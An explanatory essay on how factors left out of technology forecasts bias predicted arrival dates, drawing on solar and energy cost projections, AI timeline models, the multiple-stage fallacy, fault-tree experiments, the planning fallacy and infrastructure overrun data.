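# Systematic bias from omitted factors in forecasts of technological progress

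## What it means for a forecast to leave a factor out

Technology forecasting means trying to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform, what it will cost or how quickly people will adopt it. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the US military wanted to know which inventions would matter to it, and it now informs energy policy, company planning and the debate over artificial intelligence. No forecaster can account for every factor, and forecasts sometimes err in the same direction for years. In 2018 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a baseline scenario in which yearly additions of solar power fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) listed this as another in a run of low solar projections. The world added more than 600 gigawatts in 2025, according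 to IEA data reported in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

Forecasts have missed in the other direction too. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, since people don't live in underwater cities or commute by helicopter. But he notes that railways, cars, computers and mobile phones all did better than people expected, sometimes better than their own promoters expected. He attributes most of the difficulty to not knowing what people will want to do with a new device, or whether they will want it at all.

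Every forecast leaves some factors out. If, across many forecasts, the omitted factors speed progress up more often than they slow it down, or the reverse, then forecasters err in one direction, and a reader who knows which direction can correct for it.

An omitted factor is anything that affects the pace of progress but that the forecast leaves out. An accelerating factor makes a technology arrive sooner than it otherwise would, and a decelerating factor makes it arrive later. Which factors count as omitted depends a good deal on the forecasting method.

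### Three ways to forecast a technology

Most forecasts come from extending a trend, building a model or asking experts. (The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US review of the methods, adds scenarios and simulations, which planners use more to explore possible futures than to put dates on them.)

Trend extrapolation measures a past rate of improvement and assumes it will continue. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady historical improvement of computer chips, which forecasters extend without needing a theory of why it happens. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that trend methods in energy forecasting use one or two measured quantities, such as time or the amount installed so far, to stand in for everything that drives costs down. A trend therefore leaves out less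 than it seems to, because its slope already includes the net effect of the failed experiments, late deliveries and lucky discoveries that happened during the measured years. The forecaster misses new influences that start later and old ones that run out. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind a trend shift. The past trend doesn't show which way they will shift.

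A model built from inputs takes the opposite approach. The forecaster names the things that drive progress, estimates each one and calculates a date. The best-known example for AI is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, whose target is transformative AI, meaning roughly AI powerful enough to remake the economy. As Epoch AI, a research institute, described it in a 2023 review, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and biological evolution as yardsticks. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, from the falling price of hardware, growing budgets and algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. (Forecasters often multiply the computation by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product effective compute.)

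Factors that are not among those inputs, such as government regulation or a shortage of training data, cannot change the forecast date. Even a wide range on an input does not account for them. Cotra's estimates of the computation required ran from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations, but that range reflects uncertainty about the size of a factor she had included and does not cover factors she hadn't thought of.

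A forecast can also leave out a connection between inputs. Epoch AI points to a model of whole brain emulation (running a simulated human brain on a computer) in which brain scanning, neuroscience and computing power advance independently, although faster scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports something similar for electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Their costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, and the projected cost depends materially on which manufacturers' experience the modeller pools together, even when the assumed learning rate stays the same.

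Expert judgement is the oldest method. It can be one person's intuition or a structured process such as the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force. In Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own, over several rounds. Experts can draw on unpublished knowledge, and they may be the only source for a young technology with no data. But they weigh the factors in their heads, so there is no list for an outsider to check, and perhaps none for the expert either. The National Research Council also notes a worry that Delphi's push for consensus suppresses useful information. This matters here because a participant who has spotted a factor the others missed is, almost by definition, in the minority.

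In practice, people mix the methods. A forecaster who distrusts a model's median may adjust it by judgement to allow for what the model lacks. The result is an all-things-considered forecast, the one the forecaster believes. Factors the model omits can enter the forecast only through this adjustment.

### Unknown omissions and acknowledged ones

Forecasters omit some factors because nobody thought of them. According to the National Research Council, early forecasters missed the market for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet because they did not imagine that falling prices would combine with network effects (a phone gets more useful as more people own one). That was an accelerating factor, and IBM, AT&T and Xerox all lost by overlooking it.

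Forecasters also leave out factors they know about, usually because the factors are hard to quantify. Cotra's original model had no term for AI systems speeding up AI research before they reach human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used her model as his starting point, has described making his own "scrappy guess" at the effect until Tom Davidson's later model included it. Even when a model includes a factor, the estimate of its size can change the forecast substantially. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI able to do all of an AI company's coding work, about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before that point.

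A forecaster who knowingly leaves out a factor can probably tell whether it would speed up or slow down progress, and can try to estimate roughly by how much. For factors the forecaster doesn't know about, the only guide is whether past surprises have tended to speed up progress or slow it down.

### Dates, percentiles and bias

The arrival date of a technology is the date on which it first meets a stated threshold. Careful forecasters give probabilities for this date rather than a single year. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's original model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052, and a 90% chance only by some date after 2100. The 10th percentile is therefore 2031, and the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2052. The median is not the most probable year of arrival, and an arrival in 2045 would not by itself have shown the model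 to be wrong, since half the probability lay before 2052.

The distribution is lopsided, with 21 years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than 48 between the median and the 90th. This is normal for arrival dates, because a technology cannot arrive before the date of the forecast, but it can arrive very late or never.

Suppose forecasters give median arrival dates for twenty different technologies. If about ten arrive before their median dates, the errors are scatter, however large they are, and the remedy is to widen the range between the percentiles. If seventeen arrive early, the forecasts are biased, meaning their errors tend to fall on the same side, and the remedy is to move the medians earlier. Twenty coin tosses would give seventeen or more heads less than once in 700 tries.

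The coin comparison only works if the forecasts are independent, and often they aren't. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. The median forecasts were too high for five of the six, meaning that costs had fallen faster than forecast. Six independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would include five or more that were too high about 11% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The technologies also shared a decade, a set of policies and some investors, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, the senior author, likewise cautions in the CMCC account that the analysis covers one period and a group of correlated technologies.

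### Do surprises only cause delay?

People who forecast AI disagree about whether unknown factors are more likely to speed up or slow down progress. Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023), a three-hour written debate on the forum LessWrong, shows this disagreement unusually clearly. Habryka, the moderator, asked Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra (then at the foundation Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median forecasts were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

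Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo's timetable made too little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the joke rule that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for the rule. Kokotajlo answered that the law is just the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take. He argued that it applies when a forecaster imagines a series of steps and adds up the time they take, but not when a forecaster extrapolates a trend. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to be safe, for example. He did correct his own short scenarios because he thought they were prone to the fallacy. He could imagine reaching the milestone in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

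Cotra's argument doesn't depend on the planning fallacy. She said that if the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubt on any point makes longer more likely, because there is little room for it to shorten the estimate. Erdil gave even odds that, looking back after thirty years, he would find that a model based on computation had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had not, he expected the technology much later, since he saw no other clear route to it.

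In the comments, a reader, davidconrad, wrote that he had noticed himself and others adding fudge factors to their timelines to cover unknown unknowns. Kokotajlo replied that unknown unknowns are separate from the planning fallacy. He argued that they should add probability to both early and late dates, because there are unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers. Many people only lengthen their timelines, he wrote, which he called a huge mistake.

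The reader answered that his experience came from civil engineering and bringing consumer products to market, where the unknowns are disproportionately blockers. In chips and solar panels, they seemed to him evenly split or even weighted toward accelerants, and he asked what makes a field go one way or the other. Kokotajlo did not accept the premise. He wrote that construction and product launches are exactly where the planning fallacy applies, and added, "It's not about the world, it's about our methods of forecasting".

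This seems right as far as it goes. A construction plan assumes that each step works, so nearly any surprise causes a delay. A trend line averages over past surprises, both good and bad, so the next one could put progress ahead of the line or behind it. On that view, the direction of the error depends more on whether the forecaster imagined steps or extended a trend than on whether the subject is bridges or chips.

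But his reply addresses only half of what the reader said. The planning fallacy can explain why unknown factors in construction seem to slow projects down, but not why unknown factors in solar power would tend to speed progress up, if they do. An unbiased trend should produce solar forecasts that miss in both directions, not ones that are all too slow. His reply also doesn't address Cotra's point that it is hard to spread a forecast in both directions when the median is only four years away.

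### An error is easier to measure than to explain

Comparing old forecasts with what happened shows the direction of their errors, and it requires only the forecast, the threshold and the arrival date. It is much harder to find out whether an omitted factor caused an error, and if so, which one.

The size of a forecast's error doesn't show which factors the forecast left out. Suppose an engineer forecasts that a new kind of reactor will open in 2030, and it opens in 2036. Slow permits might have caused the whole six-year delay. Or permits and a shortage of welders might together have added ten years, while a new alloy that nobody foresaw cut four. It is also possible that the forecast left nothing out and the engineer misjudged how long the concrete would take. Even a forecast that turns out exactly right may have left out two large factors whose effects cancelled.

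A forecast that proves too slow did not necessarily leave out an accelerating factor. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey gives two possible reasons why the agency's solar projections stayed flat while installations grew, without claiming to know which is right. The modellers may have treated policy as the main or only driver and omitted an accelerating factor, the learning effect, by which the cost of solar panels has fallen 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Or the model may have contained arbitrary limits on how much variable power a grid could take, like those Koomey recalls finding for wind in an American government model. In that case, the error came from adding a constraint that did not exist in reality, rather than from omitting a factor.

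Stale data can do the same. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares the solar costs in published climate scenarios with its own forecasts and finds that 85% of the scenarios are above its median forecast. It attributes this to scenarios going out of date quickly, so that they start from costs that are too high. Meng and colleagues report as a finding that nearly all the forecasts underestimated progress, but offer structural change across the energy sector only as the "likely" reason.

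Analysts can test whether an omitted factor caused a forecast's error by rerunning the forecast with that factor included and measuring how much the error shrinks. This works for a model if someone has kept its equations and inputs. For an extrapolated trend, analysts have to judge what the line would have looked like without the new influence. For an expert's hunch, there is usually nothing to rerun, and the expert already knows the outcome when they later explain what they overlooked.

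## How a missing factor shifts a predicted date

### Steady factors are already in the trend

A trend's slope already includes the influences on progress during the measured years, so a forecaster who also corrects for them separately counts them twice. If battery capacity has grown by 10% a year while research budgets grew and raw materials stayed expensive, the 10% already reflects both. As long as both continue as before, raising the forecast for the budgets or lowering it for the materials makes it less accurate.

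A standard result in statistics gives the bias from leaving a variable out of a regression. Suppose progress y depends on two things, so that y = a + b·x + c·z, and an analyst fits a line using x alone. On average the fitted slope is b + c·k instead of b, where k is how much z rises for each unit of x in the data. The bias, c·k, is zero if z has no effect on y (c = 0) or doesn't move with x (k = 0).

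The estimate b + c·k is wrong as a measure of what x does by itself, but it is usually right for extending a trend. In that case x is the calendar year, k is the yearly growth of the omitted factor z, and b + c·k is the total yearly progress from all sources. The forecast goes wrong only if z starts growing at a new rate, k′. Progress then runs at b + c·k′ a year, and the forecast is off by a further c·(k′ − k) each year.

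The direction of the error therefore depends on how the factor changes. The technology arrives later than predicted if a factor that was speeding up progress fades after the forecast, and earlier if a factor that was slowing it fades, for example because a government issues permits faster.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extended past cost trends for 53 technologies without using any information about why each one got cheaper or more expensive. They accept that every technology has its own story, but found the long-run trends consistent enough to capture without those details. Some of the trends broke, and Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks. But their measured forecast errors include the effects of the breaks, so an error range based on those errors already allows for surprises of the usual size.

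In forecasts of AI progress, the omitted factor can be spending on computation, whose growth may soon slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI agent's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Spending on computation grew steadily over the same years, so the trend includes its effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a slowdown in that growth, assuming that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computation. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month horizon moves from 2029 to 2033.

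They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training computation. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose in nearly a straight line as computation increased by a factor of about 10,000. They don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

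A more contestable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on how much computation researchers have for experiments. Suppose half of past progress came from bigger training runs, and half from better algorithms that researchers would have found anyway. Halving the growth of computation would then slow progress to three quarters of its old speed, not half, and a forecast that omitted the independent progress would predict too late a date. A regression of the horizon on computation couldn't distinguish this case from the one the model assumes, because computation and algorithms rose together throughout the data. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without needing more hardware.

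### A gap divided by a rate

When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the waiting time is T = G/g, where G is the gap on that scale between today's performance and the threshold, and g is the yearly growth rate. An omitted factor can change G or g, and the two changes affect T very differently.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) works through an example using OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one month would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's horizon had been half as long, it would take one additional doubling, or 0.6 years. But if each doubling took twice as long, it would take an additional 4.8 years.

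It can be hard to tell a one-time gain, which closes part of the gap and then stops, from a higher growth rate, which brings every later date forward. METR's researchers noticed that horizons had perhaps grown faster since 2024, when developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought a higher growth rate was the more likely explanation.

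Suppose an omitted factor changes the growth rate by a proportion d, so that g becomes g(1 + d). The waiting time becomes T/(1 + d). Take a gap of six orders of magnitude and growth of one order of magnitude a year, which gives a forecast of six years:

| Size of the change in growth | Wait if growth is faster | Wait if growth is slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 25% | 4.8 years | 8 years |
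| 50% | 4 years | 12 years |
| 75% | 3.4 years | 24 years |

If a milestone is forecast to be six years away, growth that is 25% faster than assumed brings it forward by 1.2 years, while growth that is 25% slower delays it by two. Faster growth can bring the date forward by at most six years, but slower growth can delay it without limit.

This lopsidedness raises the mean wait but not the median. If a forecaster thinks growth is equally likely to be 25% faster than expected, as expected, or 25% slower, the mean wait is about 6.3 years. The median is still six years, because faster growth brings arrival before year six and slower growth brings it after. Widening the range lengthens the late tail, but the median doesn't change as long as faster and slower growth are equally likely.

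Cotra's argument that doubt about a four-year forecast mostly makes it longer applies differently to the mean and the median. Doubt about the growth rate could delay the predicted date by more years than it could bring it forward, but it doesn't make a late date more likely than an early one. It is therefore a reason to move the mean later but not, by itself, the median. Moving the median later requires a reason to think slower growth is more likely than faster growth, or some doubt about whether the trend is the right guide at all.

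Projects that pass through many stages are an exception. Suppose the six orders of magnitude come in a long series of small steps, each with its own independent growth rate drawn from the same three possibilities. Fast and slow steps average out, so the total is close to the sum of the mean durations, about 6.3 years. A forecaster who adds up the median durations gets six years, which is too early even though each median is correct.

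The predicted date also depends on when the change starts. If growth slows by 25% only after year three, half the gap has already closed, and the wait is seven years instead of eight. In general, a change that starts after s years gives T = s + (G − g·s)/(g(1 + d)). A later slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them remains when it starts. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower growth in computation would delay a one-month horizon by four years if the agent must succeed half the time, but by seven years if it must succeed 80% of the time.

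### Stalls and second routes

Some omitted factors would stop progress altogether for a long time: a war, a ban, or the discovery that the current approach doesn't work. Let p be the probability of such a stall, and let F(t) be the probability of arrival within t years if no stall happens. Ignoring arrivals after a stall, which come decades later, the overall probability of arrival within t years is (1 − p)·F(t). The median is the point at which this reaches one half, so

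F(t) = 0.5/(1 − p).

With p = 0.2, this gives 0.625. The new median is the 62.5th percentile of the distribution that ignored the stall.

An omitted factor can also be a different way of reaching the same goal. If an independent second route has probability q of having succeeded by time t, the technology is still missing only if both routes have failed, which has probability (1 − F(t))·(1 − q). Setting that to one half gives

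F(t) = 1 − 0.5/(1 − q).

With q = 0.2, the new median is the 37.5th percentile of the original distribution. The two shifts are the same size in percentiles.

Turning percentiles into years requires a distribution. For the six-year forecast, we can suppose the growth rate follows a bell curve centred on one order of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Probability of the omitted event | Median wait with a stall | Median wait with a second route |
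|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 20% | 6.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 40% | 7.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 45% | 9 years | 4.5 years |

A 20% chance of a stall moves the median by only about half a year, though it would add eight years to the mean if the stall lasted forty years. The median shifts much faster as the chance of a stall approaches 50%, and at 50% it jumps past the end of the stall. Two forecasters who differ only on whether that chance is 40% or 55% can therefore have medians decades apart.

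A stall that has already begun, such as a ban now in force, has its full effect from the first year, whereas a second route matters only to the extent that it might succeed before the median date. A rival approach with a 20% chance of working some time this century therefore barely affects a six-year forecast.

If both factors are missing, each at 20%, their effects nearly cancel. The median moves to 5.9 years if the stall blocks only the original route, and to 6.1 if it blocks both routes. A ban on a particular technique would probably block only the original route, while a world war would probably block both.

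### Multiplying the necessary steps

The factors a model's form leaves out can all shift the predicted date in the same direction. For example, extending METR's exponential trend gives no date for when AI will manage software tasks of any length, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that if such an AI ever arrives, the length of tasks AI can complete must have grown faster than exponentially on the way.

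A much more common one-sided form is the chain of necessary steps. The forecaster lists everything that has to happen, gives each item a probability and multiplies them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) applies this method to artificial general intelligence that could do nearly all human work at human cost or less, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

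| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
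| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1%, the last five to about 38%, and all ten to 0.4%.

A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest member, here 16%, and every further step lowers it. A forecaster can add a row for another obstacle, but can account for an accelerating factor only by raising the existing numbers. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum made this complaint in several ways. One observed that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the harm from a war over Taiwan its own step, while any boost from the same war would have to be included in the other steps, if it was counted at all. When asked how likely an invasion was to speed up progress, the commenter guessed 20%.

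Another commenter added rows for three missing events: an international race to build the technology, an expensive early AI that supplies key breakthroughs, and a surge of investment in the field. Giving each a 5% chance of putting progress back on track raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the total would still be around 3%. Sanders replied that they hadn't explicitly assigned probability to such scenarios, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and led to much higher numbers.

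The result follows from the second-route formula. When the main route has only a 1% chance, even a severe stall can remove at most that 1%, while a modest alternative can multiply the total many times over. The reverse is true of a 99% forecast, where omitted stalls are the greater concern. The commenter's figures overstate the alternatives, though, because they assume each event would be enough by itself. If the first five steps really are so unlikely together, most scenarios that miss 2043 probably miss it by decades, and a boom wouldn't close the gap. The commenter conceded this, but pointed out that even small probabilities would change the headline figure.

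The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to the steps themselves. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its mean, and answering 1/2^5, or about 3%, on the assumption that each of the five must be above its own mean. The right answer is one half, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Likewise, better algorithms can make up for scarce computation, and more capable AI can make up for clumsier robots.

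Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional. He and Allyn-Feuer would have put the chance of chip production expanding far below 46% if they hadn't assumed that AI was already succeeding. Conditioning accounts for correlation between the steps, at least if the forecaster conditions fully. A commenter doubted that the estimate for wars did so, because Taiwan matters much less once chip production has expanded massively, and Sanders called this a great criticism. But conditioning doesn't answer Christiano's objection. The chance that all five quantities are above their means is the wrong probability to estimate, however carefully it is done, because their sum can be above its mean even when some of them are below theirs.

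Christiano also thought that war was a consideration that lengthens timelines rather than a step, and that a list of such considerations should come with a list of those that shorten timelines. He didn't expect the two lists to balance, because he thought disruptions slow technology more often than they speed it up, though he also thought they raise very small probabilities by adding uncertainty.

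Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier named the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his example, the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. Forecasters should raise their estimate for the fifth stage if a candidate survives the first four, but it's hard to imagine in advance how surprised they would be by then. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which matters more as the number of stages grows. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* calculates that two dozen steps at 95% each, which feels confident, have a combined probability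 of only 29%. A true probability of 90% would require 99.6% at every step.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid. The chain rule of probability is a theorem, as a reply to that post points out, and the mistakes are treating optional steps as required and failing to condition on earlier successes. One commenter on the essay noted that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many visitors will become customers, with decent results. But a shop has records of how many visitors reach each stage, and no comparable records exist for attempts at transformative AI.

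A list of alternative routes has the opposite defect to a multiplied chain, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and each added route can only raise the total. If all ten need the same scarce chips, a single shortage could block them all, and the true chance may be not much above 5%.

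## Experiments and project records on what planners overlook

### Missing branches in a fault tree

Forecasters who list steps, obstacles or routes usually know that the list is incomplete and leave some probability for everything else, but in experiments people leave far too little.

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), asked college students why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. One group saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of those six removed. Every student estimated how many of 100 delayed trips each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

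Students moved only a small part of the missing branches' share into "all other problems", when fully allowing for those branches would have meant moving all of it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures, including those from a repeat with professional car mechanics.

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would cover the missing branches |
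|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% in the group whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

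The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the last line, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. However, the groups are too small to put much weight on the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on what researchers now call pruning bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

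A second study by the same psychologists matters more for forecasting. People who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. So a planner whose list lacks some obstacles may underestimate the total chance of trouble as well as misjudge where it will come from.

Engineers leave out connections between branches too. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to be independent. The systems' control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

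It is unclear why people neglect the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure what the branches cover, or they trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. If the last explanation is right, the students' answers were fairly reasonable.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description H has some amount of support s(H), roughly the weight of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of H against an alternative A is

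P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

People generally judge an event more probable when it is described in more detail, even though the event is the same. For example, they judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more probable than "death from an accident". Psychologists call this effect unpacking.

A researcher who spells out a cause may seem to be hinting that it matters. To avoid giving such a hint, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

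The same effect can bias a technology forecast in either direction. Suppose a forecaster sees equal support for a technology arriving by 2040 and for it arriving later, and gives each 50%. If a colleague then lists possible delays (a war, a ban, a shortage of chips) and the support for a late arrival doubles, the probability of arrival by 2040 falls to a third. If the colleague lists possible breakthroughs instead and the support for an early arrival doubles, the probability rises to two thirds. The forecast moves in both cases even though nothing about the world has changed. The students underestimated failure because a fault tree lists only things that go wrong. A list of possible breakthroughs with half its branches missing would presumably have made them underestimate success.

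The formula is only approximately right. It implies that people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses add up to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

### Forecasts of one's own work

The car experiments asked about other people's cars. When people forecast their own work, they seem hardly to think about obstacles at all.

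Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979 and described two kinds of information that a planner can use, the details of the task at hand and how long similar tasks have taken. A planner who works from the details imagines the task getting done and leaves out interruptions, such as a visit from the in-laws. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this account on students at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

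They first asked 37 students finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The students took 55.5 days on average.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by their predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
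| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

About half the students finished by their worst-case date, so that date was roughly a median forecast. The averages also understate how late the students finished, because they leave out four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

Asking for the worst case reduced the bias but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate. The typical miss was 23.2 days for the worst-case dates and 22.6 for the best estimates. The students' forecasts were still informative, since those who predicted a later date generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

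In a second experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the researchers would check their accuracy. These participants were just as optimistic, which suggests that the students had not named early dates just to look good. On average, participants were 74% certain of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished 37% of them on time.

In a third experiment, students said aloud every thought they had while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of these thoughts were plans for the work and how it would go, 3% concerned possible problems, and 7% concerned past experience. Students who mentioned their past experience were no more likely to finish on time, but so few mentioned it that this is a weak test. The experiment leaves open whether neglecting the past causes the error.

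The fourth experiment tested ways to correct the bias. Its 123 students had one or two weeks to finish a computer exercise. Some only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and a last group also wrote a plausible story in which they finished this exercise at their usual time.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished on time | Average size of error |
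|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29.3% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38.1% | 2.0 days |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60.0% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past did little unless students connected it to the task, which removed the bias but left the scatter as large as before. Students who simply copied their past record would have overcorrected and predicted much too late a date, because they remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline but finished this exercise nearly four days early. Past delays are a useful guide only to the extent that the old tasks resemble the new one.

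### Overruns by type of project

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies large projects, has spent decades comparing their budgets and schedules with the results. One set of his figures appears in the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric dam.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
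|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 122% | 65% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 44% |
| Coal, gas and oil plants | 31% | 36% |
| Wind power | 13% | 22% |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% | 0% |

Nuclear budgets are biased low, whereas solar budgets err in both directions, a difference that average overruns don't show. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), only 3% of 196 nuclear plants came in on or below budget, and 55% ran over by more than half. Of 41 solar projects, 61% came in on or below budget and none ran over by more than half. The solar pattern is what one would expect if planners had omitted no large factor that always pushes costs in the same direction.

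Researchers at Boston University compiled a separate collection of 662 energy projects, built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024, though it probably includes many of the same plants. The average project in it also cost more than planned, by 40%, and took almost two years longer, according to the University of Chicago's summary, *A new study from the Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability* (2025). Nuclear plants again had the largest average cost overrun, at 102.5%.

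Flyvbjerg attributes this to modularity in an interview for Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. A solar farm repeats the same small installation many times. If the builders overlook a difficulty, they discover it in the first few rows and know about it when they build the remaining thousands. A nuclear plant has more parts that its builders make only once, so they have fewer chances to learn from an oversight before it becomes expensive.

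*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) examined several thousand software projects and found that their overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. One project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. A single extreme project can noticeably shift the average of a large sample, so a planner who adds the average past overrun to a new budget may still be badly short.

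Overruns can come from deliberate understatement as well as omission. People who want funding have a reason to quote a low figure, and Flyvbjerg thinks they often do so deliberately. The Waterloo students had no contract to win and still finished later than they predicted, so the bias can occur without deliberate understatement. But a nuclear plant's 122% overrun doesn't show how much came from difficulties its planners never thought of and how much from difficulties they knew about but didn't disclose.

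### Hirschman's hiding hand

In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), based on eleven projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. In his view, they start projects because they can't see the difficulties, and once they are committed they find ways to solve them. He called this the hiding hand.

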